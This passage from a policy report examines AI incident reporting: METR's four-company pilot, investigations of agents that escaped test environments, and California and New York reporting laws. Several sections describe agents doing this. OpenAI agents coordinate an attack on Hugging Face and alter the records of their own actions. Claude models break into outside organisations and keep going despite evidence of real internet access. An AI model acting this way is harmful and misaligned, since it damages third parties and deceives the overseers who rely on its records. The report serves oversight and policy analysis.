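4. METR wrote a public report, sent the companies a draft a week in advance and published it in May.

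The companies could not veto the public report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required a company's approval. But they could leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. If a fifth company had started and then withdrawn, the public report would still have covered only four.

METR made other concessions. It mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

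The two incidents that companies shared "anonymously" were probably confidential reports that METR de-identified, since METR dealt with each company privately and its *Progress Report* (2026) refers to incidents that companies reported to it in private. METR could therefore have asked the companies about them, as NASA's analysts do with pilots. Readers knew only that the source was one of four companies, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

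This arrangement depends on trust in METR. In February METR (2026) described how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. It has since disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

As with the American airlines that pooled their safety data, the companies' participation is weak evidence about the effect of anonymity alone, because they also had control over their own facts, the option to leave without an announcement, and an evaluator that avoided comparing them.

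### What two incidents out of 44 can show

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of the companies' models. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's and three from OpenAI's. Participating companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

METR found more than 100 test solutions that it judged to be cheating and listed the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. For the public documents, it had an AI agent search for incidents and included every one with enough detail. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The share of anonymous incidents, 2 of 44 or about 5%, therefore depends heavily on how many of its own findings METR chose to list. If it had listed all the solutions it judged to be cheating, the share would have been less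 than 2%, even though companies were just as willing to report.

Excluding METR's own tests leaves 26 incidents, of which companies had published 24 (92%) under their own names. Companies don't need a confidential channel for incidents they are willing to publish, so this high share doesn't show that anonymity is unnecessary. The useful comparison would be between the two incidents they shared anonymously and the number they knew about but shared with nobody, which METR could not count. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

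The two anonymous incidents came from at most two of the four companies. None of the 24 public incidents came from Google or Meta, so if either company supplied an anonymous one, the channel added an incident from a developer missing from the public part of the list. But both may equally have come from Anthropic or OpenAI, which were already publishing such cases, and readers cannot tell which because the names were removed.

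Anthropic's 21 incidents could make its models look like the worst behaved, but the company may just describe more of its models' failures. Thirteen of the incidents came from a single system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Airports with high bird-strike counts had the same problem after the FAA published their names. A company that saw its competitors avoid such attention by publishing less would have a reason to shorten its own system cards, although there is no evidence yet that any has done so.

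If anonymity helps companies disclose embarrassing events, the anonymous incidents should tend to be worse than the published ones. METR scored every incident for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people, so the two groups could in principle be compared. But two anonymous incidents are too few for a useful comparison, and METR says public documents often contained too little information to grade incidents confidently.

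A company also cannot report an incident that it has not noticed. In January 2026, a month before the pilot began, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a security test. Anthropic did not find out until August, so it could not have mentioned the incident in the spring, however well METR protected its anonymity. METR's own tests avoided part of this problem because METR ran the models and examined the results itself. Like the physicians who reviewed American patients' records, it could find failures that nobody had reported, though only in the tasks it set.

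### The named incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

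Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In September Anthropic also disclosed the January incident. That month Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

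The table also uses dates from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the Associated Press's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer knew | When victims or authorities knew | What led to publication |
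|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Attack on 11–13 July | Hugging Face, before OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 20 July | Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Anthropic | The week before 30 July | Anthropic had contacted them by 30 July, but was still trying to reach one | Anthropic's own review, after OpenAI's admission |
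| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September | Anthropic's preparation of records for METR |
| OpenAI and the German-language wiki | – | – | Before Reuters published | – | Reuters' report in early September |

Anthropic also mentions an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Because the institute had its own evidence, Anthropic could not have kept the incident entirely to itself.

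### Which disclosures were voluntary?

OpenAI had little choice about disclosing its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and reported it to the FBI, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI admitted its role the day after it discovered the connection. This shows that it reported promptly under those conditions, but not what it would have done if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack.

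Before 20 July it did not know that its own agents were responsible, so its silence until then was not unwillingness to report either. It found out at least a week after the agents first misbehaved.

Anthropic's July announcement is the best evidence that a developer will voluntarily disclose a serious incident under its own name. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not detected the activity, so Anthropic might have been able to keep those break-ins secret. But there were traces outside the company. In one of the three incidents, Claude had published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository's security systems removed it.

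Telling the victims was arguably the more important decision. Once Anthropic had told them, whether or not the law required it, they could have gone to the press, so the company had less to lose by making a public statement. Anthropic named itself but not the three organisations. This anonymity protects the victims, who might otherwise hesitate to admit what an intruder reached, but it did nothing to protect Anthropic's own reputation.

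The timing helped too. Anthropic was the second developer to admit this, nine days after OpenAI, and may have expected less criticism than if it had gone first. It may also have expected journalists to ask whether its models had done the same thing.

OpenAI's bad publicity led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own records rather than keep quiet. In May, METR had published a list of cases in which agents overstepped their limits, including 21 from Anthropic's own documents, but that had not prompted the same review. The Hugging Face attack was far more serious than most of those cases, though, so its severity may have mattered more than its link to a named company.

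Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident after it had begun preparing records for METR. Outside investigators were about to see its transcripts and might have found the incident, so this disclosure is weaker evidence of Anthropic's willingness to report than the first three. It may instead show that companies search more thoroughly when they expect an investigation. Still, Anthropic chose to publish in September without waiting for METR's findings.

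The wiki incident points the other way, since OpenAI chose not to disclose it until Reuters had made it public, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI may have feared publicity, or it may have considered the incident too minor to announce. It is unclear whether the incident happened before or after the Hugging Face attack, so one cannot say that the publicity in July made OpenAI more reluctant to disclose. There is also no indication of whether OpenAI would have reported the incident to a confidential scheme.

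Two companies and a handful of incidents are too few to show which developer is more open. But in the wiki incident, a developer clearly knew about an event and kept it from the public, and the pilot's counts could not have revealed this.

### First accounts that needed correcting

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote during a test. It missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. After finding the fourth incident in that set, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

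The first search found three of the four incidents Anthropic now knows about, or 75%. That is an upper limit on the search's detection rate, because Anthropic ran both searches, used its own AI in the second, and may have missed the same kind of event both times.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. It was most concerned about Mythos 5, which kept going despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and that it had done so partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

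Accounts of OpenAI's incident also changed. In July, The Decoder reported that the agents' goal had been to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scoring worked.

Readers could follow these corrections because they knew which company and incident each one concerned. For the two anonymous incidents on METR's list, readers depend on METR to update the entry. METR could do that without naming the company, but outsiders who noticed a conflicting account elsewhere would struggle to match it to the entry.

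### What the outside investigators could see and publish

A week after OpenAI's admission, METR proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months.

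The investigation at OpenAI was much shorter. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

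OpenAI set seven questions and limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its planned remedies. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others.

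Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers all four incidents, runs for at least eight weeks and gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

The terms on which companies let METR publish also changed during the year:

| METR's work | Could the company block publication? | Could the company redact? | What could METR say about redactions? |
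|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February–March | No, but it could leave silently beforehand | Yes, and it could remove its name | METR noted those it judged highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | The published terms mention no veto | Yes, any non-public information | Whether important information was missing |
| Review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, published in October | Yes | Yes, any part | METR stated that there were none |
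| Employee-level access at Anthropic, announced in October | No | Yes, within narrow limits | METR may challenge them publicly |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. After feedback from Anthropic, they changed minor wording and some of their methodology, but they said their conclusions stayed the same.

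According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic gives newer evaluators less access, and those on its lowest tier still need permission to publish.

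### Reputation and trade secrets

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they worried that findings could leak trade secrets. Removing a company's name does little to address that worry, because a competitor can use a technical detail without knowing where it came from.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a named disclosure with parts withheld. Anthropic let METR publish, under Anthropic's name, the finding that its development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drove the speed-up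 would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

Anthropic also accepted public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

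The study and the review concern research speed, not incidents, but they suggest that a developer may tolerate criticism under its own name while refusing to release technical details. When an incident involves such details, a scheme that named the company but let it redact them might get more reports than one that published the details and withheld the name. A developer mainly afraid of losing customers would prefer the second scheme.

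### Do investigators depend on the companies' goodwill?

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation argued that it could not be fully independent because OpenAI chose the dates and the questions and could redact the answers. They pointed out that the investigators could not run the internal model most responsible for the attack. They also feared that if OpenAI disliked the findings, it could invite someone else next time, or nobody, and still take credit for having allowed an outside investigation. Some wanted a law requiring such investigations after serious incidents.

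A reader had made a similar objection to the pilot in a comment on METR's summary: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

METR concedes much of this. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after serious incidents, and this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions and supplying extra data, and thought the company had set a strong precedent.

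METR was therefore trying to preserve willingness to report by moderating what it published about a named company. Anonymity would have been useless to OpenAI by then, because the public knew its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Moderation has a drawback that anonymity does not, because readers can see that a name is missing from a de-identified report but cannot see that an investigator has left out a criticism.

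The published findings were damaging even though OpenAI had control over redactions. The report describes agents that coordinated an attack they recognised as outside their tasks and looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified record, though always on a small scale. Readers cannot check whether the redactions removed worse findings, and have only METR's statement that no other redactions were important to its conclusions.

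METR needs access from developers but does not depend on them for income. It takes no payment for this work, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and free use of their models, and the Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits.

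Companies kept working with METR after the August report. By 9 September, Anthropic had agreed to an investigation of its own incidents. METR's *Updates* also lists a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system by METR and Redwood staff, published on 22 October, though OpenAI may have agreed to the test before August. This is mild evidence that companies will keep working with an investigator after it publishes a critical report naming one of them. But the companies with the most to lose from an investigation may be the ones that never invited METR in.

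### The second exercise

METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026. Its list of updates up to 5 November includes neither a second exercise nor a report on Anthropic's four incidents. But the list also omits METR's reports of May and August, so these gaps do not mean that METR had dropped either project.

A second exercise would allow the first comparison over time, but a small rise in anonymous incidents would be weak evidence that they were becoming more common. If incidents occurred independently, two in the first round would be consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per round. METR would need about 10 in the second round before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even then, all 10 might come from one company after a single bad test, or the increase might be due to better monitoring.

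The comparison would be more useful if METR also published how many companies it had invited and how many had finished, without naming those that left. METR could also ask each company how many incidents it knew of that met METR's definition, including any the company would not describe. Dividing the number shared by that total would give a reporting rate for known incidents. Companies could understate the total, but METR could check it against a sample of their internal records, as American inspectors did with hospitals.

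## Reporting laws for AI developers and the limits of anonymity

Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier AI models to report certain serious incidents to the state. Officials learn which company reported, but the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws keep companies anonymous to the public, but they cover so few incidents that even the attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's. It is also harder to hide a company's identity in AI than in shipping, because only a handful of companies could have filed the report.

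### What developers must report

California's law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the statute as reprinted by Counsel Stack, the reporting form has to cover only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

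Members of the public can report incidents too. The state's public-records law does not apply to any of these reports, but officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that readers will not learn which AI models pose a threat.

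New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to a legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal inquiry. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says these reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

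The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. Its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, calls for much more detail than California does. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, reports should cover the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. Developers must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days.

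| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and national authorities |
| First deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| If there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | – |
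| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | The incident measures require no public summary |

California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's penalties, as agreed in December 2025, rise to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

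### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth category could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if two further conditions hold:

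- The deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it.
- It demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. They doubted that the second was met. They also found the definition circular, because reporting is meant to start thorough investigations, but a developer may need to carry one out before it can tell whether the law requires a report.

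A state official took a similar view at a legislative hearing on 10 August, saying the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. None of the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

There is no public evidence that any developer has filed a critical incident report in California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The state's list of official reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed no summary in August because the first was not yet due. Since the individual reports are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the office has received any.

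If the first summary contains no incidents, it will be little evidence about willingness to report, because developers may have had none that met the definition. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

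OpenAI and Anthropic now support wider legal duties for AI developers. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models, during training or testing, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In October Anthropic and OpenAI told the governor that they supported broader incident reporting, including cases where models evade safeguards or exceed their authority, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

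These are statements made after bad publicity, not reports, but companies have a plausible commercial reason to mean them. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A law that binds every developer removes that disadvantage, so a company might accept a duty to report incidents that it would not disclose on its own.

### Channels for near misses

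The American definitions leave out most near misses, so developers would share these only if they chose to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers flaws that could compromise safety or security, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute found few details of how the companies use the agreement, so it is unclear whether they report under it.

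Sharing an incident through the Forum reveals it to competitors but not to the public. A developer worried about its image might like this, while one worried about its research secrets might prefer to tell a regulator.

California also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* provides a portal for these summaries and for incident reports. A developer could use a summary to report a near miss, such as an agent's failed attempt to escape, but the law doesn't require this.

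Proposals for a dedicated channel go back several years, and Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected many of them. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues suggested that a neutral third party should collect incidents under non-disclosure agreements and remove the organisations' names. They reasoned that a developer that shares an incident bears all the embarrassment for a lesson that benefits everyone.

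Shrishak's 2023 proposal resembles NASA's system for pilots. Reporting near misses would be voluntary and confidential, the form would be short, and reporters would have limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party would run the database and give each reporter a receipt before removing identifying details. If a serious incident followed, the developer could use the receipt to show a regulator that it had reported the earlier near miss.

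The Future Society, a non-profit, has proposed a federal database with compulsory reports of events such as deaths and voluntary reports of near misses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena suggested letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that the law does not punish companies that look for problems. If the government received only totals, their version would hide more than Shrishak's, because officials could not ask a particular company what had happened.

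In a 2023 survey quoted by Stein-Perlman and colleagues, 96% of 51 respondents agreed that AI developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to one another. But in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They concluded that anonymity should depend on who reports and what the reporter fears. Employees who fear retaliation need it most. For companies that fear lawsuits or competitors, they say that removing identifying information before sharing reports "could assuage these concerns". Their caution is appropriate because they found little research on companies.

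They also found that systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because the two need different rules. If a regulator asks companies to report their mistakes and then fines them for what they report, the companies have reason to stay silent. One answer is to run two systems, in which companies must report serious harm to a regulator and can voluntarily report everything else to a body without enforcement powers.

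Their rail example shows that a trusted recipient and confidentiality are not always enough. NASA, which pilots trust, runs a confidential near-miss scheme for American railways, modelled on its aviation system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined. Some left because they thought it was ineffective. A tiny local line and a national railway each count as one company, so the share of railway workers covered could be much higher than 3%.

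Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will suit AI any better. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation's company programmes also depend on agreements with unions, which barely exist in AI.

Examples from car safety and cybersecurity suggest that the definition of an incident can matter more for enforcement than the promise of secrecy. When American car-safety rules were vague about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One later recalled cars for a fault it had said was not a safety issue. Some states did not require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

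The fourth category in the American AI laws is similarly open to argument. A developer that doesn't want to report could argue in good faith that its model did not "deceive" anyone, or that the incident did not raise catastrophic risk. Hiding the developer's name would remove one motive for arguing this, but the definition would still allow it.

Compulsory reporting to an authority can also improve behaviour. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security because they knew an official would hear of a breach. The study supports reporting to a regulator, but does not show that the public also needs to know the company's name.

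Wei and Heim note that companies sometimes keep less documentation when they expect opponents to use it in court. An AI developer that saves fewer transcripts for this reason may find fewer incidents, and those it misses would go unreported whether reports were confidential or named the developer.

### Can a scheme hide one developer among four?

If a scheme has four known participants and publishes an incident without a name, an outsider has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the developer, assuming all four are equally likely. A clue that fits only two raises this to 1 in 2, and a second clue that rules out one of those two identifies the developer. In a scheme with 56 companies, the number that sent reports on offshore vessels to IMCA in 2024, similar clues would leave far more doubt.

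| What the outsider knows | Four developers | 56 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Only the list of participants | 1 in 4 | 1 in 56 |
| One clue that rules out half | 1 in 2 | 1 in 28 |
| Two such clues | Identified | 1 in 14 |
| One innocent company's denial, no other clue | 1 in 3 | 1 in 55 |
| Three innocent companies' denials, no other clue | Identified | 1 in 53 |

Recruiting more developers would improve anonymity only a little. The Future of Life Institute assesses nine leading AI companies, according to KQED. If all nine joined, a single clue that ruled out half of them would leave four or five possible sources. Adding hundreds of businesses that only use AI would lengthen the list, but an incident with an unreleased model could only have come from a developer.

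The candidates are also seldom equally likely. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's documents. An outsider who used past disclosures as a guide would blame Anthropic, the developer that had been most open, for seven out of eight unnamed incidents.

Anonymity can therefore move reputational harm onto innocent companies. If the public suspects four developers equally, three-quarters of the suspicion falls on the three innocent ones. Each of them has a reason to deny involvement and can do so truthfully. Two denials leave two suspects, and a third identifies the guilty developer even if it says nothing. That developer could lie, but it would face a worse scandal if the truth came out. With 56 companies, one denial barely reduces the number of suspects, so few would bother to issue one.

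A scheme could ask its members never to confirm or deny any incident. Innocent members would then have to put up with suspicion, and one might break the rule if a major customer asked about the incident. The rule also would not bind former employees, victims or journalists.

Even partial suspicion could deter a company from reporting. In the invented example at the start of this report, a company with a short form to fill in loses 50 units if the public links it to an incident, and stays silent if the chance of that exceeds 2.8%. If readers instead assign each of four developers a quarter of the blame, the expected loss is about 13 units from reporting and 1.4 from staying silent. Real customers may ignore a rumour that names nobody, which would make the loss from reporting much smaller.

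### The details that identify a developer

A model's name obviously reveals who made it, and an editor can remove that without losing much. Other details are more difficult because they contain the lesson. After OpenAI's admission, outside experts wanted to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, which safeguards were off and how long OpenAI took to notice. Arnold and Llerena regard the answers as essential for judging how worrying the attack was. The answers would also help a reader to work out the source:

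| Detail | Why another developer needs it | How it gives the source away |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and test environment | To check for the same flaw | Developers publish descriptions of their tools, and suppliers know their customers |
| Dates | To search its own records for the same period | Readers can match them to a model launch, an outage or a victim's announcement |
| Number of agents | To judge whether its monitoring would cope | Few companies run tests with a thousand agents at once |
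| Safeguards switched off | To know whether released models could do the same | Developers describe their testing methods in system cards |

Suppose OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident to a scheme that removed names. A useful summary might have said that agents in a hacking test, with safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and had broken into a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who had read Hugging Face's announcement would have recognised the attack and learned that an AI developer was responsible. They would have needed only one or two more clues to identify the developer.

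A safer summary would be that agents had left a test environment and entered another organisation's system. That would conceal the developer, but tell other companies little more than that such an incident can happen. Anonymising useful reports is easier in the offshore industry, because many vessels use similar thrusters and a failed circuit breaker looks much the same on one vessel as on another.

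In the real incident, Hugging Face said on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent was behind the attack, but nobody publicly named the agent's developer until OpenAI came forward on 21 July. The anonymity therefore did not end through re-identification. However, five days is too short to show whether it would have lasted, and Hugging Face and the FBI had evidence that ordinary readers lacked.

Near misses inside a company are easier to disguise than attacks on outsiders, because no outside victim has a date and a server log to compare with the report. A scheme could also hold reports for a year and publish several together, which would make dates less useful for identifying the company. Other developers would run the same risk in the meantime, so the scheme would still need a quick, private way to warn them of urgent flaws.

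### Hiding a name does not hide a secret

Removing a developer's name from a report reduces harm to its reputation, but the technical details can still harm it competitively. Suppose a developer reports that a new training method made its model much better at long tasks, and that the model then began to conceal its mistakes. Competitors who read an anonymous report describing the method would learn that it works. They would gain very little from a report that omitted the method, but if that report named the developer, customers would learn who had the problem.

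California's law says the summary it requires must be anonymised and, separately, must leave out trade secrets. Officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing a report to another agency, but they may still pass it on.

Some technical details are dangerous to share even in an anonymous report. An account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker until the software's owner has fixed the flaw. Stein-Perlman and colleagues also warn that reports of some incidents could point other developers towards risky research. Delaying a report or restricting who receives it addresses these problems better than removing names does.

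The published version of Wei and Heim's study also suggests that lawmakers could clarify, among other matters, how antitrust law affects the sharing of safety information between competitors. Leaving a developer's name out of the public version of a report gives it no reason to fear an antitrust case less, since the authorities could still find out who took part.

### The case for confidentiality

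Confidentiality is most useful for near misses that nobody outside the company would otherwise discover. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, no victim will complain and a regulator is unlikely to find out, so a scheme has to make reporting only slightly more burdensome than staying silent.

Incidents that cause no harm may also far outnumber harmful ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio in AI, but if it is similar, a scheme that received only named reports of serious harm would miss most of the opportunities to learn before a disaster.

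Publicity can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. A company that searches its transcripts and publishes everything it finds will appear less safe than one that never searches. If it can report the results confidentially, it gets advice and credit from the authority without giving competitors bad publicity to use against it. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a risk assessment creates a duty to disclose, but no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments, developers have a reason to skip them or do them badly.

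These arguments assume that developers would use a confidential channel. According to the summary of a study by Dixon and Frase for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. CSET recommends combining voluntary reports with compulsory ones and reports from the public. In rail, most companies never joined a voluntary scheme. Confidentiality removes one reason not to report, but a busy developer may still see little benefit in filling in the form.

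### The case for naming developers

When reports leave out developers' names, customers cannot use them to choose the safer company, and a careless developer faces no consequences for its record. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, complain that the public has no independent way to tell an AI company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. They support a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would license outside organisations to check developers' safety measures. They go too far in saying that the public learned of the attacks only because the companies chose to disclose them, since Hugging Face announced the attack on itself before OpenAI did. But they are probably right about break-ins that the victims had not noticed.

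Secrecy can harm the best developers too. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. A de-identified report likewise casts suspicion on developers who had no part in the incident.

Outsiders can check whether a company kept its promises only if they know which company it is. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken California's law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could compare the commitment with the model release because both had OpenAI's name on them. The allegation concerns publication, not an unreported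 incident, but outsiders would also need names to spot an incident that contradicted a developer's safety claims.

Victims need the developer's name most urgently. An organisation that an AI agent has broken into must find out what the agent took, change its passwords and decide whether to sue. The incident-reporting section of SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state but not the victim, although data-breach laws may require that. A confidential scheme can meet this need by requiring the developer to notify victims privately, though the victims could then go to the press.

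Comparing named developers fairly would require knowing how much their systems are used, as well as how many incidents they report. If one company reports 10 incidents in 10 million hours of agent use and another reports four in 1 million, the first has more incidents but a quarter of the rate. McGregor points to aviation, where governments know how much flying takes place. Even a rate would mislead if the second company searched its records more thoroughly. Airports that recorded strikes involving small birds had this problem when journalists ranked them.

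### A named report with an anonymised public version

California and New York have chosen much the same compromise as Europe's aviation regulators, in which names go to the authority but not to the public. The authority can notice when one company keeps having the same problem, but readers of an anonymised summary cannot.

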